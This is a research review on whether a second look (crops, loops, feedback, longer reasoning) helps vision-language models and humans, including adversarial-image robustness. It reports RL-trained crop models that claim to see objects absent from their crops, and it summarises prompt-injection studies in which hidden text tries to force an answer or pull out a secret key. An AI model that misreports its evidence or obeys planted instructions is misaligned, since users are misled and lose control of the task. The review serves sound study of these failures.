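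A more detailed first pass provides much of the benefit of a zoom. Among the V\*-Bench questions that needed a zoom when the images were shrunk the most, the two Qwen models answered about 70 per cent correctly without zooming when given the images at their original resolution. Similarly, in the comparison between loops and layers, a deeper single pass could do much of what a loop does.

But zooming still helped when the image was already at its original resolution and a zoom could add no pixels. It raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on V\*-Bench from 79 to 94 per cent and Qwen3-VL's from 84 to 95. Enlarging the whole image before the first pass might close this gap, but it would use far more tokens. Making a 247-token image eight times wider and taller would take about 15,800 tokens, while an enlarged crop of one region adds 256. A second look lets the model use tokens on the part that matters,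 which it can identify only after processing the image and the question.

Isolating the region is the remedy closest to Tsotsos's selective tuning, because it removes the surroundings and leaves the object at the same size. It was the least demanding fix for about 22 per cent of the failures on V\*-Bench and ZoomBench and 12 per cent on TextVQA. On these benchmarks, representing an object with too few tokens seems to be a bigger problem than interference from its surroundings. But the benchmarks favour small targets. The elephant in the living room was large, and enlarging a large object may not help a detector that mislabels it.

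### Wrong regions and harmful crops

Ge and colleagues gave the models the right region, taken from the benchmarks' annotations. Researchers call such information an oracle because a working system would not have it. They also asked each model to find the region on its own. On the most heavily shrunken images, the models' boxes covered the centre of the target for only 19 to 62 per cent of questions. Qwen2.5-VL gave no box for 38 per cent of the V\*-Bench questions.

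When the models used their own boxes, 33 to 78 per cent of the failures that the right region would have fixed were not fixed by any of the remedies. At this level of shrinking, the models had more trouble finding the right place than reading what was there. A coarse first pass therefore limits the second look by making the object hard to find as well as hard to recognise.

Zooming also turned a confident correct answer into a wrong or less confident one for 2 to 6 per cent of all questions, even though the crop showed the right region. The rate depended on the model, the benchmark and how much the image had been shrunk. On TextVQA at the original resolution, zooming rescued 19 of Qwen3-VL's answers and harmed 39. Its accuracy stayed at about 75 per cent because some other answers improved without meeting the strict definition of a rescue.

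Ge and colleagues did not investigate the harmful cases. Their percentages for the four remedies also exclude failures that zooming could not fix, which made up most of the failures on ZoomBench. When images were shrunk the most, adding the right crop raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on ZoomBench from 22 per cent to only 39 per cent.

### Do models use what the crop contains?

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train models to crop images, rewarding a model when its final answer is right. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether three models trained to use crops, DeepEyes, PixelReasoner and CodeV, made any use of what the crops contained.

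The researchers let each model request its first crop on V\*-Bench questions, then replaced the returned image with either one showing the object in question or a random region without it. They then read the model's next piece of text to see whether it described the object as present. The table also includes FaithTwI, a model they trained themselves.

| Model | Object present but denied (%) | Object absent but reported (%) | Correct overall (%) |
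|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6 | 98.8 | 50.0 |
| PixelReasoner | 2.3 | 56.9 | 70.8 |
| CodeV | 87.9 | 0.7 | 55.2 |
| FaithTwI | 8.7 | 2.2 | 94.5 |

A model can evidently crop the right region of an image and still not use the crop. DeepEyes reported the object almost every time, whatever the crop contained. CodeV nearly always reported not seeing it, although its training had specifically rewarded it for cropping the right region.

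The models also gained little from cropping. All three cropped on more than 94 per cent of questions, but cropping raised their accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. DeepEyes was less accurate on V\*-Bench with the tool than without it, and PixelReasoner lost 1.1 points on the very large images of HR-Bench 8K.

To see how this happened, Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training and tested the model along the way. Its accuracy on V\*-Bench without any crops rose from 71.9 to 83.3 per cent, although it used the tool frequently during training. Over the same period, the rate at which it reported the object in crops that did not contain it rose from 51.7 to 100 per cent. Training with crops had improved the first pass, but the model's descriptions of the crops had become useless as evidence of whether the object was there.

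Zhao and colleagues suggest that many training questions were too easy. If a model can answer from the whole image, it earns the reward even without using the crop. As its first pass improves, it can answer more questions this way, so the reward does less to train it to use the crop.

Their remedy is to keep only the questions for which the right crop still helps. At intervals during training, they measure how often the current model answers correctly with and without that crop, and select questions that satisfy

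$$\mathrm{acc}(\text{image and crop}) - \mathrm{acc}(\text{image alone}) \geq \delta$$

where δ is the smallest gain they accept. If the model answers a question correctly 30 per cent of the time from the image alone and 90 per cent with the crop, the gain is 60 percentage points. Later in training, when the model gets it right 85 per cent of the time without the crop, the gain is at most 15 points and the question may drop out. They also reward the model for answering without the tool when it can do so reliably.

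FaithTwI scored 90.1 per cent on V\*-Bench and 77.3 per cent on HR-Bench 8K. The Qwen2.5-VL model it started from scored 78.5 and 67.9 per cent. These scores don't separate the benefit of the crops from any improvement in the first pass. The training set also included pictures in which the researchers had blurred or covered the object, and the correct response was that the question had no answer. This directly teaches a model to notice when something is missing, so the better descriptions may not be due to the selection rule alone.

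These findings are compatible with those of Ge and colleagues. A good crop can help a model correct a wrong answer, but a model trained on questions it can already answer may learn to request crops without learning to use them.

### Animals with five legs

A model may also be able to look at an image again but not do so. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made pictures in which something familiar was slightly wrong. They added a leg to 91 animals and a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, added or removed stars and stripes on national flags, and changed the number of rows on game boards. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

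All five models identified and counted everything correctly in unaltered pictures. The researchers asked questions about altered pictures, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", and the right answer was always no. The models answered an average of 25.11 per cent correctly, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

As with Zhaoping's tilted dots, a score below chance suggests a definite wrong answer. But *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) points out that vision-language models tend to answer yes to yes/no questions, which alone would lower these scores.

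The counting questions avoid this problem, and the models did even worse on them. Their accuracy averaged 17.05 per cent across all the altered pictures and 2.12 per cent on the animals' legs. About three-quarters of their answers gave the number that would be correct for the unaltered version.

Asking the models to double-check their answers, or to rely only on details in the image, helped only marginally, and asking them to locate the items before counting them did not help significantly. A version of o4-mini that could crop and zoom used its tools on just 30 per cent of the questions, and its accuracy rose only from 23.18 to 25.08 per cent. Vo and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. The model recognised a puma and assumed it had four legs without checking. Something similar may have happened when GPT-5 missed a train in an office in the ORIC benchmark.

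Removing the background helped far more. For photographs, the researchers cut out the object. For drawings such as flags and chessboards, they removed or changed the surrounding pattern. Average accuracy rose from 17.05 to 38.14 per cent, and the share of answers giving the usual number fell from 75.70 to 35.12 per cent. That fall was about twice the rise in accuracy, so the models often stopped giving the usual number without finding the right one.

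A simple classifier that Vo and colleagues trained on the output of the models' vision encoders identified the number of legs with 95.26 per cent accuracy, so the legs were not too small for the encoders to register. One pass had captured the information, but the language model's expectations apparently overrode it. Sending the image through the encoder again would not fix that unless it also weakened those expectations.

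People needed time for this task too. With limited viewing time, they scored between about 45 and 96 per cent on the benchmark, and they counted the legs almost perfectly after two seconds.

### Have newer models improved?

Alzahrani and colleagues tested the same idea with new images and newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B. They made 554 pairs of pictures that differed only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit with two ears and one with four. People chose the right number for 98.9 per cent of the ordinary pictures and 97.5 per cent of the altered ones. Sixteen models averaged 91.6 per cent on the ordinary pictures and 49.5 per cent on the altered ones. When the models got an altered picture wrong, they gave the usual number 77 per cent of the time.

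This is much better than 17 per cent, but the difference doesn't measure progress, because the two studies tested different models on different pictures. The multiple-choice format explains little of the gap, because accuracy on altered pictures was still 46.8 per cent when the models had to supply the number themselves. The human scores also overstate how well one person would do, because each is based on the majority answer of 25 people, which removes individual mistakes, while each model answered alone.

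Larger models were not consistently better. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary pictures, at 96.9 per cent, but only 47.5 per cent on altered ones, behind two open models with about 30 billion parameters. Vo and colleagues found that larger versions of two open models were more biased than smaller ones, but most model families in the newer study improved with size.

The models wrongly gave the usual number of parts for 64 to 67 per cent of the pictures with parts removed, compared with 22 to 36 per cent of those with parts added. A missing leg, unlike an extra one, leaves nothing in the image to prompt a second look.

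Alzahrani and colleagues tried several ways of making the models look more carefully. The table shows the average gain on altered pictures.

| Change | Models tested | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Blur everything except the parts to count | 16 | 4.3 |
| Warn that some pictures are altered | 16 | 4.3 |
| Let the model reason before answering | 4 | 3.8 |

None of these closed more than about a tenth of the gap with people. The blur is the closest to a crop, but it helped much less than removing the background did in the earlier study, perhaps because a sharp feather or leg still identifies the animal. When the models gave the usual number, they attended less to the parts they had to count, and increasing that attention reduced the bias. This fits the earlier finding that the information gets through the encoder but does not reach the answer.

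Unless stated otherwise, the models answered without reasoning first, and the study gave them no cropping tools. The scores therefore measure recent models on one quick answer, not the best they could do with a second look.

### Looking again without a crop

Qian, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LoopVL*, built a vision-language model that goes over an image several times internally. Its encoder runs only once, but its language model loops. The language model consists of two stacks of 16 layers, called L and H, which run in the order

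$$L \to L \to L \to H \to L \to L \to L \to H$$

The L stack makes frequent small updates, and the H stack combines them and sets the conditions for the next cycle. The loops update the visual tokens along with the words of the question, so the second cycle works on visual tokens that the first has already changed. At the start of each cycle, the model also mixes in some of the original visual tokens. The model stores 32 layers but has the computational depth of 128.

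Qian and colleagues compared it with ordinary models trained on the same amount of data. The table gives scores on three benchmarks. MMStar and RealWorldQA contain general questions about pictures, and ChartQA contains questions about charts.

| Model | Layers stored | Layers run | MMStar | RealWorldQA | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoopVL, about 1 billion parameters | 32 | 128 | 63.47 | 70.98 | 74.52 |
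| Single pass, about 1 billion | 32 | 32 | 55.33 | 55.29 | 51.12 |
| Single pass, deeper, about 4 billion | 78 | 78 | 61.33 | 66.54 | 75.24 |
| Single pass, wider, about 4 billion | 32 | 32 | 60.47 | 66.01 | 75.56 |

LoopVL was far better than the single-pass model with the same number of stored layers. It also beat each of the larger models on five of eight benchmarks, with slightly less training computation. This extends the earlier finding on small networks that loops save parameters. None of the single-pass models ran as many as 128 layers, so the comparison doesn't show whether looping is better than using the same number of separate layers.

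Qian and colleagues tested whether the repeated processing of the image mattered, or only the extra processing of the question. They let the second cycle read the visual tokens but not change them. Accuracy fell on all four benchmarks tested, and it stayed below the normal model's even when they trained a model under this restriction from the start. So updating the model's representation of the image more than once seems to help.

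They also measured the model's attention in 32 examples and found that it became much more concentrated on a few visual tokens at the start of the second cycle. On a scale from 0 for an even spread to nearly 1 for a single token, concentration rose from 0.405 to 0.858. In some examples, places the model had largely ignored in the first cycle were now among those getting the most attention. The researchers call this a "Visual Aha Moment".

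The measurements don't fully support what the name suggests. The jump always comes where the second cycle begins, which is a fixed point in the computation, so it isn't a sign that the model has detected a problem. The researchers selected the eight examples used for the detailed maps, and they caution that a shift in attention does not by itself mean better accuracy.

LoopVL also can't take longer on a harder picture. It uses two cycles for every picture, and when Qian and colleagues ran the trained model for three, its MMStar score dropped from 63.47 to 58.20. With four cycles, the score dropped to 24.00, and with only one, most of its answers were unreadable. A model trained with a variable number of cycles might work better when the number changes.

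Cropping and looping address different weaknesses. A crop gives an object more tokens and sometimes new pixels, but the model has to decide to crop, choose the right place and then use the result. LoopVL doesn't need the first two steps, but it can't recover detail that the encoder lost in its only pass. In the study by Ge and colleagues, reusing existing tokens alone fixed only 4 to 19 per cent of the failures at the strongest shrinking, though those models, unlike LoopVL, had not been trained to reprocess their tokens. The 16 benchmarks in the LoopVL study do not include V\*-Bench or ZoomBench, so nobody yet knows how many of the errors fixed by cropping would also be fixed by an internal loop.

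## Does a second look protect against adversarial images?

The pictures so far confused networks with hidden parts, small details or objects out of place, all of which people can see. An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered on purpose so that a model misreads it, often too slightly for people to notice. The attacker usually starts with a correctly labelled photograph *X* and searches for a nearby image *X*′ that makes a chosen wrong label as probable as possible:

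$$\max_{X'} \; P(\text{wrong label} \mid X') \quad \text{subject to} \quad |X'_i - X_i| \leq \varepsilon \ \text{ for every pixel } i$$

The limit ε is the most that any pixel value may change. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, an ε of 8 lets a pixel value of 100 become anything from 92 to 108. Each change is tiny, but thousands of them chosen together can greatly change the network's output.

People usually read adversarial images correctly. If they do so because they process an image for longer than a single pass, then people who get only a glimpse should make the same mistakes as the network. Their errors should go in the direction the attacker chose. A higher error rate alone would not be enough, since a short glimpse makes most things harder to recognise.

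### Sixty-three milliseconds

An attacker can't calculate which alteration would best fool a human brain, but an image that fools several networks often fools another that the attacker has never seen. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, used this to try to fool people. They altered each photograph to fool ten convolutional networks at once, and blurred the networks' input away from the centre to imitate the eye. The altered images fooled two other networks, which weren't used to make them, between 57 and 89 per cent of the time.

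Thirty-eight people then sorted photographs as cats or dogs, spiders or snakes, or broccoli or cabbage. Each photograph appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten random patterns of 20 milliseconds each. This technique, called backward masking, should limit recurrent processing. People then had at least two seconds to press a button. The adversarial changes shifted pixel values by up to 32 levels, which was noticeable but not enough to make a cat look like a dog to someone with time to look.

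In one control condition, the researchers turned the pattern of alterations upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped pattern degrades the photograph about as much as the original pattern does, but it changed the answers of the two further networks on at most 1.5 per cent of images. The table shows how many people did worse on the adversarial images than in each comparison condition. Some people took part in more than one kind of session.

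| Session | Worse than on unaltered photographs | Worse than with the pattern upside down |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 29 of 35 | 22 of 35 |
| Spiders and snakes | 19 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 21 of 32 | 23 of 32 |

The effect is less consistent in the comparison with the upside-down pattern, which is the fairer comparison. Across all trials, the difference in accuracy was clear for the pets and vegetables (*p* < 0.001) and borderline for the spiders and snakes (*p* = 0.05).

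Another condition tested whether the alterations pushed people towards a particular answer. People saw something that was neither option, such as an aeroplane altered to resemble a dog, and still had to answer "cat" or "dog". In all three kinds of session, they chose the attacker's option significantly more than half the time, so the alterations did more than degrade the picture.

This bias was significant in the fastest third of answers but not in the slowest third. Slow responders had no extra time for a second look at the photograph, because the masks appeared at the same moment on every trial. Elsayed and colleagues suggest the difference arose because people answered quickly when an alteration worked well and made them confident.

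### Does more time help?

The experiment supports one half of the prediction, that people with very little time are vulnerable to the same attacks as networks. It hardly tested the other half, that more time protects them, because no group sorted the whole set of images at a longer exposure. For one spider that many people took for a snake, the researchers compared the brief viewing with an email survey of 13 participants. Otherwise they relied on the photographs still being easy to recognise without a time limit.

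Elsayed and colleagues give two explanations for that ease. Lateral and top-down connections may make people more robust. Alternatively, people with time may be just as vulnerable, but to different images, because attacks designed on single-pass networks don't work on a brain that has had time to use feedback. Eye movements are another possible explanation. The photographs were about 14 degrees wide, while the sharpest part of vision covers only about the central 5, so people with more time could have inspected the edges and texture directly.

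More time doesn't remove the effect completely. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran and colleagues gave people more time to choose between two altered versions of a photograph, for example by saying which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than two levels.

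This result shows a bias in a forced choice, which is much weaker than a mistake. Someone who picks one of two photographs of a vase as the more cat-like still knows that both show a vase, whereas a network may label the same picture "cat" with high confidence. But the result is evidence against the idea that a second look makes people immune. Human vision apparently responds to some of the same faint patterns as the networks, and longer viewing does not fully remove that response. The result is compatible only with a weaker prediction, that extra processing keeps the patterns from determining what people think the picture shows.

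### Networks that check their own answers

If feedback protects people, adding it to a network should make the network harder to fool. Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, built a convolutional network that uses its answer to reconstruct what it should have seen:

1. An upward pass turns the image into features and then into a score for each label. The network also records which units responded and which positions won the pooling.
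2. A downward pass starts from those scores and records, and generates the features that would fit them.
3. The network moves its current features *h* part of the way towards the generated features *g*:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \eta\,(g_{t+1} - h_t)$$

4. The mixture goes up through the network again and produces new scores.

If a feature's value is 0.8, its generated value is 0.2 and the step size η is 0.5, then the new value is 0.5. In theory, the attacker's alterations fade because they don't fit any object the network can generate. This counts as a second glance, but a wrong first answer could make the result worse, as with the cat that gains stripes. To reduce that risk, the downward pass uses the scores of all the labels, not just the top one.

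On small pictures of clothing, a network with this feedback resisted attacks better than one without it, although neither had trained on adversarial images. The advantage was larger for stronger attacks, and later steps corrected some wrong first answers.

Huang and colleagues then combined feedback with adversarial training, the standard defence, in which a network trains on altered images that are labelled correctly. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with an ε of about 8 levels.

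### Attacking the loop

A defence must be tested against an attacker who knows how it works. If an attacker ignores the loop and designs an image to fool the first pass, later passes may correct the error. This is weak evidence of protection, because a better-informed attacker can unroll the loop and search for an image that still fools the network at the last step.

Huang and colleagues attacked their network using either the gradient, which measures how each pixel affects the answer, or estimates of those effects made by trying out small changes. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that the networks still classified correctly. The feedback network could answer from its last step or from the average of all its steps.

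| Attack | Plain network | Feedback, last step | Feedback, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 78.7 | 80.3 |
| Gradient, first pass only | 42.3 | 48.9 | 48.7 |
| Gradient, whole loop | 42.3 | 49.4 | 55.0 |
| Trial and error, first pass only | 66.6 | 68.8 | 71.6 |
| Trial and error, whole loop | 66.6 | 51.5 | 58.8 |

A network's safety depends on its worst result under attack, which was 42.3 per cent accuracy for the plain network and 48.9 per cent for the feedback network answering from its last step. Feedback added 6.6 points with little loss of accuracy on unaltered images, but the attacker still succeeded about half the time. On the pictures of clothing, feedback raised the worst result by only one to two and a half points.

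Even this gain may be overstated. Attacks that use the gradient did far more damage than trial and error against the plain network, as expected, but the two did nearly the same damage when they targeted the whole loop. Some of the loop's operations switch abruptly between two settings, so the attacker can only approximate their gradient, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the attack. Trial and error doesn't need the gradient, and when it targeted the whole loop, the feedback network did worse than the plain one.

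Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had warned in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that a defence can look strong because it hides the gradient, even though the images that fool it still exist. The figure of 48.9 per cent is best read as an upper limit on how well the network would do against a stronger attack on the loop.

Croce and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, independently tested a range of related defences that do extra computation on each image to resist attacks. None improved significantly on ordinary defences without the extra computation, and some made the underlying network easier to fool.

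### Which part of the feedback helps?

Alamia, Choksi and colleagues (2021), in *On the role of feedback in visual processing*, separated the parts of a similar loop. Their networks follow predictive coding, a theory in which higher areas of the brain predict the activity of lower ones and the two exchange signals until the predictions fit. The activity *m* of layer *i* changes at each step according to

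$$m_i(t+1) = \mu\,m_i(t) + \gamma\,F_i + \beta\,B_{i+1} - \alpha\,\nabla\epsilon_i$$

The four terms are memory of the previous step, the signal from below, the prediction from above, and a correction that reduces the layer's error in predicting the layer below. The researchers first trained the network's connections on clean images. They then froze the connections and trained only the weights μ, γ, β and α on noisy images. The noisier the images, the greater the weight on predictions from above.

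The feedback networks also did better on noisy images than single-pass networks, including larger and deeper ones. But the comparison favours the feedback networks, because their four weights were adjusted on noisy images, while the single-pass networks were trained only on clean ones.

Alamia and colleagues unrolled a network with three convolutional layers for ten steps, with and without feedback, so that every version had the same depth. They measured how much an attacker had to alter an image to fool each one. The stronger the predictions from higher layers, the larger the alteration had to be. Error correction didn't help on its own, and it slightly reduced robustness when added to the predictions, perhaps because it amplifies whatever the attacker has added. So the kind of loop matters as well as the number of steps. However, the network was very small, and the researchers used standard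 attacks not adapted to this defence.

Choksi and colleagues built the approach into Predify, a software package that adds such feedback to existing networks. Alamia and colleagues used it on two much deeper networks, but their published tests of those networks covered noise and other common corruptions, not adversarial attacks.

### Reasoning for longer

Reasoning models do a different kind of extra processing by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. A user or developer can let them write more steps. When the input includes an image, each step can use the stored visual tokens again.

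In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning protected OpenAI's early reasoning models from attacks, without training the models against them. Most of the tests used text. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage, which the attacker filled with text meant to make it answer 42. As the model reasoned for longer, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero on many such tasks. People who tried to break the model by hand needed an average of 11 attempts at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest.

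More reasoning didn't always help. It often failed when the attacker wanted harmful information, because the attacker could rephrase the request until it was unclear whether answering would break the rules. In some arithmetic tests, a little more reasoning made the attack more successful at first, apparently because the model needed some computation to follow the attacker's pattern. An attacker could also make the smaller model reason less.

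The researchers used a version of o1 that accepts images. They tested it on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and on Attack-Bard, a set of images whose pixels other researchers had altered by up to 16 levels to fool Google's Bard. On both sets, accuracy generally rose with more reasoning. It also rose on the unaltered versions of the Attack-Bard images, so some of the gain may reflect better recognition in general.

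The gain on Attack-Bard was small. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacks' success rate fell from 46 to 39 per cent at the highest level of reasoning shown. The images were also old and made to attack a different model. Zaremba and colleagues did not let an attacker adapt them to o1, which would be equivalent to attacking the whole loop.

### When the intermediate steps count

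Zaremba and colleagues judged only the model's final answer. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), Wu, Xiang and colleagues also judged the reasoning that led to the answer. They tested 12 open models, using only text, and varied the length of the reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

The models' final answers confirmed the earlier pattern. When an attacker hid instructions in a document, one model, QwQ-32B, ignored them about 35 per cent of the time with the shortest reasoning and about 75 per cent with the longest. Its success at protecting a secret key rose from about 60 to 80 per cent. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed.

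When the researchers looked for the forbidden content in the reasoning itself, the trend reversed. Another model, R1-Qwen-14B, resisted hidden instructions about 90 per cent of the time with the shortest reasoning and less than 20 per cent with the longest. Simple probability explains part of this. If every token has at least a probability *p* of containing something harmful, the probability that it appears somewhere in *L* tokens is

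$$P \geq 1 - (1 - p)^L$$

If *p* is one in 10,000, this probability is about 1 per cent for 100 tokens and 80 per cent for 16,000. The model may reject the harmful content before it answers, so the damage depends on who can read the reasoning and whether anything acts on it. Wu and colleagues point out that a model that uses tools acts before it has finished reasoning. A vision model that crops images also does this, although nobody in this study attacked one.

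### Extra computation helps robust models more

McDonald and colleagues propose that reasoning did so little for images because extra computation helps more when the model's training data resemble the components of the attacked data. If a model can't make sense of an altered image, it has no reliable information to reason from.

One study compared three vision-language models of the LLaVA family on attacked images. Averaged over four benchmarks, the model with no adversarial training scored 1.0, the one whose vision encoder was made robust by further training scored 20.1, and the one with adversarial training throughout scored 61.5.

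In one test, each model had to describe a photograph of baseball players with an insult printed on it. An attacker altered the pixels to make the model repeat the insult. Half the time, the prompt also told the model to ignore any text in the image. The table shows the attacker's loss after 300 rounds of adjusting the image. A higher loss means the model was less likely to repeat the insult.

| Adversarial training | No warning | Warning |
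|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| Encoder only | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Throughout | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The warning greatly helped the most robust model but didn't help the others. Each figure averages only two runs. A warning gives the model something to check its answer against, but it isn't the same as longer reasoning.

In another test, the researchers made a robust reasoning model by retraining only the vision encoder of InternVL 3.5, then tested it on Attack-Bard. Longer reasoning helped the retrained model much more than the original, which gained little. Given a picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the retrained model mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning. The original mentioned it four times, described it as absent, and gave the wrong answer.

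The original did go back to the snout, but each look used the same visual tokens, which the attack had already corrupted. Here a second look adds to the protection that training gives the first pass, but can't replace it.

Attacks on robust models also look different. To make the most robust LLaVA model call a football a cube, the attacker had to make the ball's shape visibly more cube-like. The unprotected model gave the same answer when the attacker added what looked like noise and left the ball round. When McDonald and colleagues gave the robust model a written reminder that the ball was round, the attacker needed many more iterations and produced an even more convincing cube, one that might make a person hesitate too.

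### A fly's view of a collision

*Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) studied this question using motion instead of photographs. The networks had to predict whether an approaching object would hit the viewer, and the attacker could change the pattern on the object's surface.

One of the networks was RAFT, which estimates motion between video frames and refines its estimate in a loop. The researchers ran it for 1, 6 or 12 rounds. Twelve rounds made it more robust to noise, flicker and attacks that could use its gradient. They made no difference when the attacker had no access to the gradient, or when the altered surface came from an attack on another network. More rounds made it less robust to fog and camera shake. The number of rounds had little consistent effect in versions retrained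 on coarse images like those a fly's eye would produce.

RAFT's protection disappears when the attacker stops using the gradient, a pattern similar to the one in Huang and colleagues' network. Longer loops may have made RAFT harder to attack using the gradient without making it much harder to fool.

The researchers also tested FlyNet, a model of the fly's visual system based on a map of its real wiring. FlyNet has 45,669 neurons and some recurrence, but signals travel mostly forwards, and it updates its state once per frame without refining its estimate for that frame. It withstood noise, flicker, shake and fog well while using a tiny fraction of RAFT's computation. It did not withstand deliberate attacks, and two similar networks without the fly's detailed wiring did better against every attack.

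FlyNet probably resists ordinary disturbances because it combines information over time, which smooths out anything that changes from frame to frame. A plain single-pass network also became more robust to all of these disturbances when the researchers gave it 5 or 10 frames instead of 2, so extra views of a moving object can help without any feedback from a first answer. The researchers trained only one network of each kind, so some of the differences between designs may be due to chance.

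The attacks on FlyNet exploited a weakness that real flies share. To detect expansion, which signals an approaching object, the fly's visual system relies on a comparison like this one:

$$g = \big\langle C_{\text{in}}(t-\tau)\,C_{\text{out}}(t) - C_{\text{out}}(t-\tau)\,C_{\text{in}}(t) \big\rangle$$

*C* is the contrast at two neighbouring points, one nearer the centre of the view than the other. The delay τ is short, and the brackets mean an average. If a bright patch (+1) moves outwards across a grey background (0), the first product is 1 and the second is 0, so *g* is positive. If the patch turns dark (−1) as it moves, *g* is negative, and the object seems to recede.

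This is the reverse-phi illusion, and it made FlyNet miss collisions. The adversarial surfaces also made *g* negative, without any flicker. When Garcia-Duran and colleagues designed a surface only to lower *g*, without using the network, FlyNet's estimated probability of a collision fell to about 0.3. Real flies turn the wrong way when they see reverse-phi, and people see the motion reversed too, despite the feedback in human vision.

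## What else could make vision networks brittle?

When people recognise a picture that a single-pass network gets wrong, the network's lack of loops is rarely the only difference between them. In *Seeing eye-to-eye?*, van Dyck and Gruber (2020) taught 65 people and three single-pass networks to tell apart seven kinds of apes, monkeys and lemurs, using 15 photographs of each. They then tested both groups on photographs twisted into a whirl or tinted red, green or blue. On the tinted photographs, people typically got 81 per cent right. One of the networks, ResNet-50, got 24 per cent, although it had scored 76 per cent on ordinary photographs. Van Dyck and Gruber had predicted a gap because the networks lacked loops, but they tested no network with loops. People and networks also differ in what they have seen before, which could matter just as much.

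A fairer test of a rival explanation is to fix the suspected fault while keeping the network single-pass. If the network becomes more robust, the improvement didn't require a second glance.

### Texture and other shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that gives the right answer on the training pictures but fails elsewhere. If nearly every cow in the training set stands on grass, a network can do well by recognising grass.

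In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that networks trained on ImageNet rely on texture in this way. They used software to give objects of one category the surface of another, such as an aeroplane with elephant skin, and counted how many answers matched the shape and how many the texture:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Adults score about 0.96 on this measure, while standard networks usually score between 0.2 and 0.4, according to *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025).

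*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the 2019 test exaggerated the difference. The borrowed textures also contained colours and pieces of outline, and they covered the background as well as the object. People answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to judge by shape.

Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80 per cent of its original accuracy when they smoothed away the texture. It kept 83 per cent when they cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the squares, which destroys the overall shape. With a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up the shapes of parts, it kept 28 per cent, while people kept 76 per cent. So the network seemed to depend more on the shapes of small parts than on texture.

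The same design kept 62 per cent after a modern training procedure, probably because the training was longer and altered the pictures in more varied ways. Training alone therefore closed about 70 per cent of the gap with people. Some other recent designs, including versions of EfficientNet and MobileNet, still depended heavily on local shape. The size of the gap is uncertain, because most of the test pictures were ones that a ResNet-50 had recognised with high confidence, and shuffling adds edges that no photograph contains.

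People in this experiment saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask. Fast feedback may have helped them, but their advantage over the older network didn't come from a slow, deliberate second look.

### Growing up with blurry vision

In 2019, Quanta Magazine suggested that the slow maturing of human vision might matter more than re-examining a scene. Lu and colleagues tested this by training networks on a "developmental visual diet". They altered the training pictures to imitate human vision at increasing ages, up to 25 years, as training went on.

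The alterations covered sharpness, colour and contrast. For a picture *w* pixels wide and a viewer with visual acuity *x*, the width of the blur in pixels was

$$\sigma = 4 \cdot \frac{20/600}{x} \cdot \frac{w}{100}$$

A 224-pixel picture is blurred by about 9 pixels at an acuity of 20/600, but by only 0.3 pixels, which is hardly visible, at the normal adult acuity of 20/20. The pictures began in grey and gradually gained colour.

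For contrast, the researchers broke each picture down into patterns of light and dark stripes, from coarse to fine, and deleted the patterns that were too weak for a child of that age to see. The threshold at an age of *t* months was

$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1 - C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}$$

where *P*max is the power of the strongest pattern, *C*ₜ is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, and β and λ are settings. Suppose β is 0.0001 and λ is 100. When *C* is 0, the software deletes every pattern with less than one 10,000th of the strongest one's power. At 200 months, with *C* at 0.9, the limit drops to one 200,000th.

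Lu and colleagues applied a version of this diet to seven convolutional networks and two vision transformers, all standard designs without loops. The diet changed only the training pictures, so each network still processed a test image once, at full sharpness, in the same number of steps as before.

Shape bias rose substantially in every design. A ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million ordinary pictures had a shape bias of 0.34. One version of the diet raised this to 0.70 and also raised accuracy from 63 to 65 per cent. A stronger version reached 0.83 but lost about four percentage points of accuracy, and a version tuned for shape reached 0.90.

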